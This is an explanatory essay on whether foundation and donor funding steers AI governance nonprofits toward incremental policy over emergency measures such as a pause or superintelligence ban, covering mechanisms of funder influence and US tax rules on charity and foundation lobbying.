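# Does foundation funding push AI governance groups toward incremental policy?

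## What exactly is the claim, and which funders does it concern?

Some critics of AI philanthropy argue that the foundations and large donors who fund AI governance work steer it toward incremental policy and away from emergency responses. Incremental policy adds to existing rules step by step, through measures such as reporting duties, whistleblower protection, audits or standards. An emergency response aims to quickly stop or sharply limit a danger. For AI, that could mean pausing development of the most advanced systems, banning superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work), or creating legal power to shut systems down.

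Versions of the complaint differ in how much they blame on money. Gabriel Alfour, who designed the lobbying plan of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that most AI policy groups care too much about respectability, and so avoid telling lawmakers plainly that AI might cause human extinction. He also blames friendships with people at AI companies and a taste for over-clever plans. Funders are only part of his explanation, and they appear mainly where they ask him why they should not back some "less problematic" project instead. An appeal to donors on the Effective Altruism Forum, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, focuses on money, but it complains that funders favour research over advocacy, which is different from favouring incremental policy. A think tank can use a research grant to design a treaty to halt AI development, and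 advocates can lobby for incremental laws. Most of the laws that the appeal itself praises are incremental: evaluation requirements, disclosure mandates, liability rules and whistleblower protection.

### Why AI governance groups live on grants

An AI governance group is usually a nonprofit that tries to influence the rules under which companies and governments build and use AI. Some of these groups mainly do research. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, says in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it supports one of them, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The center compiles data on AI investment, semiconductors and governance efforts for policymakers, researchers and journalists. Other groups do direct advocacy, asking lawmakers or officials to adopt a particular policy. The Center for AI Policy,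 a Washington group that has since closed, turned policy ideas into draft legislation and pressed Congress to act on it. ControlAI reports that since mid-2025 it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and congressional staff, and has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials.

AI governance work has few paying customers. Senators do not pay for briefings, and people who might benefit from a safer rule would benefit whether or not they contributed. When announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that many kinds of advocacy have diffuse benefits that are hard to turn into revenue, while frontier AI companies gain quickly from new capabilities and leave much of the risk to others. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) adds that civil society groups without steady, independent money lose the expertise and staff they need to take part in rule-making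 or act as watchdogs. This dependence gives funders an opportunity to influence the groups, but it does not show whether they use it or in which direction.

### Four sources of money

Legacy foundations, such as Ford and MacArthur, are endowed, general-purpose institutions that existed before AI became a grant area. In 2023 several of them joined a coalition of ten philanthropic groups that worked with the Biden administration. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* lists Packard, MacArthur and Open Society among the members. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* describes the coalition's purpose as mitigating harms and promoting responsible use. A later coalition, Humanity AI, sounds more combative. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*,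 MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, says the stakes are too high to leave decisions to a handful of companies.

These announcements mostly use the vocabulary of workers, communities and civil rights, but the funders' interests are not strictly limited to those subjects. In 2023, a small Ford Foundation grant to the Institute for Advanced Study paid a working group to write policy frameworks for both near- and long-term harms. A director at the Omidyar Network, a newer philanthropy that moves in the same circles, co-wrote *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, whose title suggests a faster approach than incremental policy.

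The second source is Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff, according to an interview with Tuna in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate possible grants and recommend them to Good Ventures and, increasingly, to other donors. Preferences can therefore affect grants both when the staff decide what to recommend and when the couple decide what to fund. The arrangement began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Coefficient Giving became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder in AI safety by far.

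Some wealthy people give more directly. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*. The institute later published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises rounds of grant applications. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities, along with milder measures such as labelling requirements. Good Ventures is also one couple's fortune, but a large professional staff stands between the couple and the groups that apply.

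Small donors are the fourth source. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* argues that individuals of any means avoid both the legal limits and the worries about reputation that constrain institutions. Even if that is true, an advocacy group needs a great many small donors to replace one large grant, and not every group seeks them. ControlAI was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more when the appeal went out. Companies also give, and Anthropic, for example, has paid into the lobbying group Public First Action. But corporate gifts raise a question about conflicts of interest that the claim about foundations does not cover.

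### What critics mean by a "traditional foundation"

Critics who say that traditional foundations tame AI policy often have Coefficient Giving in mind, but the term "traditional foundation" fits it poorly. Its founders, Tuna and Moskovitz, set it up in reaction to traditional philanthropy. When they began to plan their giving around 2010, people in the field often advised Tuna to follow her passions. She told the Associated Press, in an interview published in The Chronicle of Philanthropy as *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), that philanthropy would miss some of its biggest opportunities if every major donor did so. The couple instead built a research organisation that compares causes by their importance, how neglected they are, and how much progress money can buy. Legally, it is a limited liability company with affiliated nonprofits, not a classic foundation.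 Journalists do not always make this distinction, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy had earlier called the organisation, then named Open Philanthropy, simply "a foundation".

The distinction matters because the usual explanation for foundations' timidity, that trustees want consensus and fear embarrassment, does not automatically apply to Open Philanthropy. In 2016 it said it was open to projects with more than a 90% chance of failure if their expected value was high enough. The successor page, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, still welcomes "weird" ideas and states that grants do not require consensus. Under this stated policy, a long-shot campaign for a worldwide ban might appeal to the funder.

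Such a campaign could still fail other tests on the same page. Coefficient Giving wants clear goals and legible outputs, turns down projects when it cannot tell what success would look like, and weighs the chance that a badly run advocacy campaign sets back its own goal. Tuna told Stanford PACS that with uncertain bets the organisation looks for signs that "incremental progress is possible even if the ultimate goal is distant". She was talking about progress across all the causes she funds, not about the strength of a policy. A campaign for a total ban can make incremental progress by persuading one lawmaker at a time. Alfour, in a reply to readers of *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, describes his own aim as an "incremental sequence" of increasingly difficult political actions.

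### From voluntary standards to a worldwide ban

Policy demands can be put in order by how tightly they would bind AI developers. Five real proposals mark the range:

1. Voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.
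2. Duties to plan, report and submit to audits. California's SB 1047 would have imposed these on developers of the largest models, along with protection for whistleblowers. The governor vetoed it in 2024.
3. Licensing, with emergency powers in reserve. The Center for AI Policy proposed a federal authority that would license advanced systems, monitor hardware and hold power to shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. Developers would face strict liability for extreme harms, which means liability without proof of fault.
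4. A national pause and ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place, and to outlaw superintelligence for good.
5. A worldwide ban. ControlAI advocates a global prohibition on developing superintelligence, binding on companies and states alike.

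This order reflects severity, which is only loosely related to urgency. The Center for AI Policy's proposal is the clearest case of a measure that is both incremental and urgent. Much of it is ordinary regulation: an agency, a licence, a liability rule. Yet the Center wanted it at once, because it thought that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and that no government could do so without first securing computing resources, understanding the risks and preparing to close projects down. If a legislature waits for an emergency to create the shutdown power, it may have no officials who know where the chips are. The Sanders–Casar bill combines incremental and urgent elements in another way, since its pause would end once a regulator is operating and has set rules and review processes.

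People who do not fear extinction from AI can also want urgent action. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, called the US Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI a stalling tactic and demanded enforceable law while there was still time to pass it. ControlAI wants drastic action to prevent extinction, but it refuses to support moratoriums on AI data centres because, it says, they do not address that risk. Sorting groups into "incremental" and "emergency" therefore requires looking at what their demands would do and when, rather than at how severe they sound.

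### What would count as bias

Bias here means a difference between what groups ask for and what they would ask for if the same money came from funders who cared whether a group was competent but not how severe its demands were. The comparison keeps the money the same because many of these groups would not exist without grants.

The definition applies to the field as a whole as well as to each group in it. Suppose ten equally able groups apply for grants. Four want a pause and six want reporting rules, and the funder funds only the six. No group has changed its programme, but none of the funded groups wants a pause, whereas a funder with no preference between the two policies would on average have produced a share of 40%.

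A moderate agenda alone cannot show bias, because it is only one half of this comparison. The staff of a group that asks for audits may believe audits are the right policy, or they may privately want a ban but judge that Congress will not pass one. That judgment is plausible. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported long odds for the Sanders–Casar bill in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. American tax law also limits how much lobbying many nonprofits may do, whatever their donors want.

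A radical agenda doesn't prove that a group is independent of its funders either. Groups that apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund know that Tallinn favors off-switches, and some may make stronger demands as a result. To outsiders, the whole field can seem to lean toward emergency thinking. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, objects that resources go to the speculative danger of superintelligence, and cites OpenAI's grants for research on the safety of superhuman systems. Those grants pay for technical work rather than policy demands, so they are weak evidence about lobbying, but the objection shows that critics disagree about which way funding distorts the field.

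The claim holds only if funders prefer incremental work, their preference changes what groups do, and the merits of incremental work do not explain the change.

The claim requires funders to have a preference about how severe or urgent a group's policy demands are. Evidence of other preferences is easy to find. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it sometimes identifies outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures declines, and gave as an example some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. This preference about which political groups to be associated with doesn't establish one about policy demands, since a conservative group may want a ban or nothing stronger than export controls.

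It is harder to show that the preference changes what groups do, because that requires some view of what a group would otherwise have done. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that money in policy work affects a group's "positioning and influence", but by this it mostly means how the group looks to its audience. A right-of-centre organisation, for example, benefits from right-of-centre funders. Alfour's account in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* comes closer to showing a change in behaviour. He writes that ControlAI began with short campaigns on several topics, including deepfakes, "to get things going funding-wise", and only afterwards raised money for a sustained campaign on extinction risk. Although this is one founder's account of his own group, written to win an argument, and the group did eventually find donors for the blunter message, it describes funding shaping a group's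 agenda for a time.

Critics and funders are most likely to talk past each other on whether funders chose incremental policy on its merits. A donor who funds reporting rules because they seem more likely to pass and to reduce the danger will have the same grant record as one who funds them for fear of looking extreme. One reader replied to Alfour that it is still an open question whether campaigning for an immediate moratorium does more good than supporting better testing of AI models and the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that does such testing. If funders compared the two honestly and chose the second, critics may still think they chose badly, but they would have to argue that as a disagreement about strategy.

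## How could a funder change a group's demands without giving orders?

Some funders ask for changes openly. *Change Can Be Good* (Tremblay-Boire, 2014), a draft paper that includes a pilot study of 52 Canadian charities, found 15 where a funder had tried to impose a new activity or alter an old one. Only three complied, and one of them later went back to its original structure. Tremblay-Boire points out that some charities may have been unwilling to admit that they gave in. Still, if foundations could only make open requests, they would have rather little control over what their grantees do.

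Resource dependence theory explains why a funder may not need to ask a group to change its demands. The organisation theorists Pfeffer and Salancik argued in 1978 that organisations change their goals when their survival depends on it. Whoever supplies a critical resource has power over the recipient, especially if nobody else supplies it. Tremblay-Boire uses the theory to predict that nonprofits with one or two large funders are more likely to take on work outside their mission, while those with many funders lose more time to applications and reports. Tremblay-Boire also predicts that strong competition for grants makes both problems worse.

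The theory predicts strong pressure on AI safety groups, because one grantmaker is much larger than the rest, but it doesn't predict the direction of that pressure. A group that depends on a donor who wants a worldwide ban has as much reason to please its donor as a group whose donor wants better audits.

### Selection

In the earlier example of ten applicants, the funder rejected every group that wanted a pause. A milder preference also changes the mix of demands in a field. Suppose 20 groups apply for grants, of which twelve want incremental policy and eight want emergency measures. The funder accepts half of the first kind and a quarter of the second, which makes six incremental groups and two emergency ones. The share of groups that want emergency measures is 40% among applicants but 25% among grantees, though no group changed its position. Someone who interviewed the eight grantees would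 find no sign of pressure, because they all believe what they say.

The effect can also build up over time. If rejected groups close and new groups imitate the funded ones, urgent groups may make up only 25% of the next applicants. The same acceptance rates would then reduce their share of funded groups to about 14%.

For *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former analysts at foreign policy think tanks and four people who had managed grants. They concluded that funders have the most influence through selecting whom to pay. Analysts who support nuclear deterrence may hold that view sincerely, but analysts who reject it are less likely to get funding. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and the study concerned funding from governments that rely on nuclear weapons and companies that build them. Those funders have a clear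 interest in what analysts conclude, which a philanthropist may lack.

A funder can favour moderate groups without having a view about policy. Edward Walker, in a chapter of Jasper and Duyvendak's *Players and Arenas* (2015), reviews research which finds that foundations tend to pick moderate movement organisations, partly because only professional organisations can meet their reporting requirements. If the groups that want a halt to AI development are younger and smaller than the rest, requiring detailed accounts could leave fewer of them with funding.

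### The same figures without bias

A funder could also end up with a list of six incremental grantees and two urgent ones because the urgent applications were weaker. The table shows two hypothetical ways the funder could have arrived at that list. In both, reviewers who don't know which applications were funded sort all 20 into strong and weak, judging only how able each group is, and the funder rejects every weak one.

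| | Applications | Funded | Strong applications, if the funder is biased | Strong applications, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental policy | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Emergency measures | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The published grants are the same in both versions. Only the rejected applications differ, with two strong urgent groups among them in the biased version and none in the other. Chance could also produce the pattern. A funder who picked eight of the 20 groups at random would fund two or fewer urgent groups about 26% of the time, so a single small round of grants proves very little.

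Rejected applications are therefore the most useful data, and funders rarely have a reason to publish them. Even with the full pile, reviewers would face a difficulty: an application's merit depends partly on whether its policy can succeed. A reviewer who thinks that Congress will never pass a pause will mark down a well-run campaign for one, and may be right to. One way round this is to compare the urgent applications with incremental ones that have equally poor prospects. If the funder accepts long-shot disclosure bills and rejects long-shot pause bills from equally able groups, low odds cannot be the reason. (The funder might still think that a pause would do less good if it passed, which would be a disagreement about policy rather than about competence.)

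Another check is whether other donors fund the rejected groups. If a second donor takes on two of the rejected urgent groups, the field has six incremental groups and four urgent ones, and the urgent share is back at 40%. The first funder's preference then has no effect on the mix, although the groups may have lost months looking for money. If donors who openly favour emergency measures also turn a group down, the group's weakness explains the rejections better than bias does. But donors talk to one another, and a second rejection adds no evidence if it just repeats the first donor's opinion.

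### Self-censorship

Self-censorship, unlike selection, changes what a group asks for. For example, a director whose group's grant runs out next spring might draft a statement calling for a halt to frontier AI development, then ask for stronger testing instead because she remembers, or imagines, that the funder finds such calls embarrassing. The funder never sees the first draft and might not have minded it. Eliza Lockhart, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes how money can shape the ideas that reach policymakers without "a clear transactional moment".

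All but one or two of the nine analysts in *No such thing as a free donation?* admitted to censoring themselves. Direct interference was much rarer, but people in a field may need only a few examples to learn what to avoid. One interviewee described a think tank that closed after its largest donor, a government, suddenly cancelled its funding. The interviewee was sure the government was reacting to the think tank's critical work on nuclear deterrence. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was its ability to withhold future grants.

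Resource dependence theory suggests that having more donors might weaken a funder's influence, but the analysts disagreed about the effect. One thought that a mix of donors increased intellectual freedom. Another complained that donors with conflicting interests pushed writers towards bland statements that none of the donors could dislike. *The price of independence*, from On Think Tanks, recommends a variety of funders but also reports Pelopidas's warning that variety can hide a conflict of interest.

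Researchers need to follow the same group over time to detect self-censorship. The closest model is a study of corporate giving, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021). It matched comments that companies and nonprofits sent to US federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016 with grants from the companies' foundations. When a company's foundation had given to a nonprofit in the previous year, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were.

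Bertrand and colleagues consider two explanations. Under "comments for sale", nonprofits change what they write in return for money. Under "comments facilitation", companies find nonprofits that already agree with them and pay for them to be heard. Comparing grantees with non-grantees cannot separate the two, so they also compared the same company and nonprofit at different times, and found that their comments were more alike just after a grant. This counts against the idea that the company just picked a lasting ally. Companies could still be timing their gifts for moments when a nonprofit happens to agree, but the timing would have to be very precise.

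The same design could work for AI governance. A researcher would compare a group's public statements before, during and after its first grant with those of groups that applied and were turned down. The rejected groups are needed for comparison because a group may soften its demands for reasons unrelated to funding. For example, a group that wants a pause may start asking for audits after a year of hearing from congressional staff that a pause has no chance. If the rejected groups soften their demands just as much, the grant is probably not the cause.

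This comparison would miss a group that softened its demands before it applied for funding. To detect that, researchers would need early drafts, founders' older writing or anonymous surveys of what staff privately want. They would also need to know when the money arrived, but the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* reports that more than a third of the top US foreign policy think tanks disclose nothing about their donors.

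### Results that fit into a grant period

Many grants last a year or two, after which the grantee must report what it achieved. If the funder counts certain outputs, the grantee has a reason to produce those and drop work that isn't counted. Tremblay-Boire describes a funder that measured success by the development of affordable housing. One grantee thought minor repairs to existing homes would do more for its neighbourhood, but repairs did not make a nonprofit a high performer under that measure. A grantee in that position can argue with its funder, at some risk, or switch to developing housing.

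Funders can also leave a whole field for lack of visible results. According to an article from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations stopped funding work on nuclear risk because they saw no measurable progress towards policy goals.

Groups with severe demands can also report countable results, so measurement does not always favour incremental policy, even though a reporting rule can pass within two years and a treaty probably cannot. ControlAI's goal is a worldwide ban, yet its figures for congressional briefings and messages to lawmakers would fit easily into a grant report. The work most at risk is preparation for an event that may not come during the grant, such as drafting emergency powers or keeping experts on call for a crisis. If measurement causes groups to cut such work, it should shrink after a funder introduces new targets, while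 the group's stated goals stay the same. Measurement may also have no effect. Fifteen of the charities in Tremblay-Boire's pilot study said that they collected information for funders separately from what they used to evaluate their own programmes, and figures that nobody inside a group uses are unlikely to change its work.

### Embarrassment, and what grantmakers know

A funder may expect more blame for a visible failure than for a missed success. Suppose a grant for work on reporting rules has an even chance of doing 10 units of good, for an expected value of 5. A campaign for an immediate halt has a 5% chance of doing 200 units, for an expected value of 10, so it is the better choice. But if the campaign also has a 20% chance of embarrassing the funder and doing 40 units of damage to its standing, that takes 8 off the campaign's value and leaves 2, so the funder pays for reporting rules.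 If the campaign would have worked, nobody will find out, and the funder's standing does not suffer.

The numbers are invented, and it is unclear how much grantmakers fear embarrassment, but there are signs that some do. Walker lists the possible fallout from ties to radical groups among the concerns of foundations that support social movements. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The ‘Warping Effects’ of Philanthropy* (2020) quotes an annual report of the Rosenberg Foundation, which supported farmworkers in California. The foundation wrote that almost everybody approves when farmworkers build houses for themselves, but "not everybody approves if they decide to go on strike".

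Coefficient Giving says it tolerates projects that will probably fail, but this doesn't show that it would tolerate a public failure, since most failures attract little attention. A research project that leads nowhere embarrasses no one, while a protest that goes wrong may put the funder's name in the newspapers. A funder may also be cautious for the sake of the cause. If one group's stunt makes lawmakers refuse to meet other groups, part of the 40 units is a real loss to the cause, and a funder who cared only about results would subtract that part too.

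One could test whether a funder dislikes a demand or only the way it looks by comparing how the funder responds when different people make the same demand. If it pays a retired general to argue for a pause but refuses an equally capable protest group with the same request, it is worried about image. If it refuses both, it may object to the pause itself. Giving through intermediaries, or on condition of anonymity, would also suggest concern about image.

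Grantmakers' own careers could affect their choices more innocently. A former researcher can tell whether a policy paper is good but may have no idea whether a plan to win over a Senate committee is sensible, and will probably score the plan lower because of that doubt. Former researchers are also more likely to know and trust applicants who do research.

Grant reviewers' professional habits could plausibly influence funding, but they would favour research over advocacy rather than incremental policy over a ban. A funder could test for this by randomly assigning similar applications to former researchers and former advocates, then comparing the scores in its own records. If the two groups score advocacy applications similarly but disagree about applications that call for a pause, something other than professional habit is causing the disagreement.

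### Slow money

Grants can take months to arrive, and a political opportunity may pass before then. US federal agencies usually give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, as Bertrand and colleagues note. A group that needs a new grant before it can hire someone to write the comment will often be too late. Restrictions on existing grants make this worse. On Think Tanks warns that short-term project funding tends to confine organisations to questions the donor has already chosen, so a group may have money but be unable to spend it on a sudden crisis.

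Applications and reports also take up the time of the people who would respond. Erica Kohl-Arenas, a historian quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, argues that paperwork and meetings with funders distract movement leaders from organising.

Slow funding hinders urgent work on both modest and ambitious proposals. If the vote is next week, a group waiting for a grant can't campaign in time for either an amendment that strengthens an audit requirement or a pause bill. Slow funding therefore pushes groups towards work that can wait, and only indirectly towards modest demands. If so, groups with reserves or flexible grants should react to surprises within days, while groups on project grants should react after the next funding round. If groups with plenty of spare cash are just as slow, the grant cycle isn't what holds them back.

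### The donor's own interests

Donors may also have investments or political allies to protect. A donor who owns shares in an AI company could lose far more from a long halt in AI development than from reporting requirements. That donor might choose grantees who favor reporting requirements without ever mentioning the shares, and grantees who know about the shares might infer which policies the donor prefers. The donor might instead favor strict rules if they would hurt a competitor more.

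The evidence comes from large American companies, not individual philanthropists. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) found that corporate foundations give more in the districts of members of Congress whose committee seats make them important to the company. They estimate that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may have a political motive, which is 2.5 times what companies give through political action committees, the bodies that handle campaign donations. Most corporate charity has no detectable political purpose. Their later work, *Hall of Mirrors*, describes a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. Around that time, the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear".

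This influence is easier to detect when the donor's circumstances change. If a donor sells the shares and its grants then move towards stricter policy, while other donors' grants do not, the shares were probably part of the reason. The influence of political loyalties is harder to trace because they seldom change on a known date. And a donor's reluctance to fund conservative groups shifts the field's overall demands only if those groups want different policies from the rest.

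Some of a funder's interests are too general to show up in a list of shareholdings. Maribel Morey, a historian of philanthropy, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that foundation leaders and trustees have often benefited from the existing order, and so want change without too much disruption. This is a reasonable suspicion about old foundations, but the same reasoning would lead us to expect caution from nearly every wealthy donor, and some of them fund campaigns to halt AI development.

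### How money can make a group bolder

A grant that is guaranteed for five years and not tied to a project can also let a group annoy lawmakers, companies and even the funder and still pay its staff. One analyst interviewed for *No such thing as a free donation?* said it helped to know that the think tank's main funder could not easily pull its money, but still avoided some sensitive topics. If secure funding makes groups bolder, their language should become sharper after a long grant is signed and more careful as renewal approaches.

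Studies of government funding also suggest that financial dependence does not always silence nonprofits. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) examined religious organisations, social service agencies and other nonprofits that exist mainly for purposes other than advocacy. According to a summary by the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2004), its results cast doubt on the fear that public money makes such groups withdraw from politics. *Fear the Government?* (2016), a meta-analysis of 38 studies, found a slight positive association between a nonprofit's government funding and its level of policy advocacy, the opposite of what we would expect if funders routinely silenced the groups they fund. However, these findings concern the amount of advocacy, and a group could advocate more while making milder demands. Foundation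 funding may also have different effects from government funding.

Some foundations have given up control. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent nearly $700 million on preventing tobacco use between 1991 and 2009, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the foundation passed the money to coalitions in 40 states and to local organisations willing to push for higher tobacco taxes or smoke-free zones. Leslie Crutchfield, who studies social movements, thinks the most successful recent movements had donors who shared power in this way. Her examples are mostly movements that won, so they can't show how often movements failed even though their donors shared power.

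Finally, groups can raise money by warning of catastrophe. A donor who believes that AI might kill everyone has little reason to fund a voluntary standard, and may look for groups that openly share that belief. Competition for grants can also encourage groups to take this position. Tremblay-Boire cites a theory that new movement organisations choose narrower goals when many others seek the same funding, much as companies try to make their products distinctive. In a field crowded with moderate think tanks, a group can stand out by demanding a ban.

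If the funder in the example of 20 applicants reversed its acceptance rates, accepting a quarter of the incremental groups and half of the urgent ones, it would fund three incremental groups and four urgent ones. The urgent share would rise from 40% of applicants to 57% of grantees. Merit could again explain the difference, because the urgent groups may have been better.

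## What does American tax law stop a foundation from paying for?

Foundations must obey American tax law, which limits what charities spend on influencing legislation. If the limits restrict campaigns for emergency measures, such as a halt to AI development, more than campaigns for incremental ones, they could make the field more moderate even if no funder preferred moderation.

The rules differ for public charities, which raise money from a variety of sources, and private foundations, which raise it from only a few (Chung 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, Congressional Research Service). Both are types of 501(c)(3) organisation. A think tank with several donors is usually a public charity and may lobby within limits. The Ford Foundation is a private foundation and has to pay tax on almost any lobbying it does.

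### What counts as lobbying

The Treasury's definition of lobbying, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, is narrower than the everyday meaning. Talking to a legislator or a legislator's staff is direct lobbying only if the speaker refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. An appeal to the public is grass roots lobbying only if it meets both conditions and also encourages people to act, for example by giving them a senator's phone number or a petition to sign. A proposal can be "specific legislation" before anyone has introduced it as a bill.

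A charity can brief a Senate office on how AI could help someone build a biological weapon without this counting as lobbying. The briefing becomes lobbying if the charity adds that the senator should vote for a licensing bill.

Research has its own exception, which the regulation illustrates with pesticides. A charity may publish a study concluding that a pesticide is extremely harmful and that a pending bill to ban it is much needed. The study may even name the undecided senators on the committee. It doesn't count as lobbying as long as it gives the facts on both sides fully enough for readers to reach their own conclusions and doesn't tell them to write to those senators. By the same reasoning, the exception covers a fair study that recommends outlawing superintelligence just as it covers one that recommends yearly audits.

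### How much a charity may spend

A public charity can choose to have its lobbying measured against fixed spending limits, under section 501(h) of the tax code. The limits rise with the charity's budget, but more slowly than the budget does. For a charity that spends $2 million a year on its charitable purposes, the bands in Chung's report work out as follows:

| Part of the budget | Rate, all lobbying | Amount | Rate, appeals to the public | Amount |
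|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 | 3.75% | $18,750 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | 2.5% | $12,500 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 | 1.25% | $6,250 |
| Total | | $250,000 | | $62,500 |

The $250,000 includes the $62,500. The table on the IRS page *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the same total, calculated as $225,000 plus 5% of whatever the charity spends above $1.5 million. No charity may spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying without paying tax, and *Lobbying*, a June 2026 guide from the law firm Venable, confirms that the cap and the sliding scale still apply. A charity reaches the cap at a budget of $17 million, so the largest groups can spend only a small fraction of their money on lobbying.

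A charity that exceeds the limit pays a tax but doesn't immediately lose its exemption. If the $2 million charity spent $300,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the extra $50,000, which is $12,500. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying averaged more than 150% of the limit, or $375,000 a year, over four years. Unpaid volunteers' time doesn't count towards the limit, but the cost of training them and printing their petitions does.

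Most charities never choose these limits. Chung cites a 2012 law article that put the share that do at under 2% of those eligible. Charities that don't must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of their activities, and no statute or regulation defines "substantial". Courts have accepted lobbying that took between 5% and 20% of a charity's spending, but they also consider how much time it takes and how central it is to the charity's purpose. A cautious director could easily decide to lobby much less than the law allows.

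### What a private foundation may pay for

A private foundation owes a 20% tax on money it spends on lobbying, and a manager who knowingly approves the spending may personally owe a further 5%, up to $10,000. A grant counts as lobbying by the foundation if the foundation earmarks it for lobbying. A non-binding letter of general information from the IRS (2004) defines earmarking as an oral or written agreement that the grantee will use the money to lobby.

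Without such an agreement, a general support grant is normally free of tax even if the charity later spends it on lobbying, as the IRS's *General support grants to public charities* confirms. A $2 million charity funded entirely by general support from foundations could therefore spend $250,000 a year lobbying Congress for a ban on superintelligence, if it had chosen the fixed limits and none of its funders had earmarked the money.

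If a grant is for a particular project, the limit is instead the cost of everything in the project except lobbying. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) gives the example of a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 of lobbying. A foundation may give up to $180,000, and if it gives the full $200,000, it owes tax on $20,000. A foundation may rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures, and according to the IRS letter, it need not consider who else is funding the project. Two foundations could therefore give $100,000 each and cover the whole project, including the lobbying, without either owing tax.

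### 501(c)(4) groups and political action committees

A 501(c)(4) group may spend all its money on lobbying. It may also campaign in elections, as long as that isn't its primary activity. Donors can't deduct their gifts to such a group, and Aprill (2019), in *Examining the Landscape of 501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations*, calls the lost deduction the "tax price" of this freedom. If a deduction saves a donor 30 cents in tax per dollar given, a $1 million gift costs the donor $700,000 when it goes to a charity and the full $1 million when it goes to a 501(c)(4).

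According to the law firm Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying overview for private foundations*, a foundation that gives to a group that isn't a public charity must oversee how the group uses the money, and the grant agreement must expressly forbid lobbying. So a foundation can pay a 501(c)(4) for research but not for lobbying, which is probably why the group became a 501(c)(4).

The rules on funding political action committees are even stricter. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) notes that tax law bars 501(c)(3) organisations from election campaigns altogether, so neither a foundation nor a charity can contribute. Gifts to these committees aren't tax-deductible either.

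Living donors can avoid these rules by giving their own money. Moskovitz and Tuna could use their personal money to pay a 501(c)(4) to lobby for a pause, but Ford's trustees couldn't use the endowment for this. In a field that depends heavily on living donors, the obstacle to lobbying is often its cost rather than a prohibition.

The Supreme Court upheld this system in 1983, in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. As Chung recounts, the Court found that Congress had declined to subsidise the lobbying of the group that brought the case, but had not silenced the group. The group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) and take deductible gifts for its other work through a separate 501(c)(3). Many advocacy organisations now use this two-part structure.

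### Is it lobbying to ask for a treaty or a pause?

A treaty that needs the Senate's consent becomes "legislation" when the President's representative begins negotiating its terms with other prospective parties. Until then, a charity may urge the State Department to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence without using any of its lobbying allowance. Once talks begin, pressing the negotiators or senators for particular terms would count as lobbying. Asking Congress for a resolution supporting such a treaty counts as lobbying at any time, because resolutions are also legislation.

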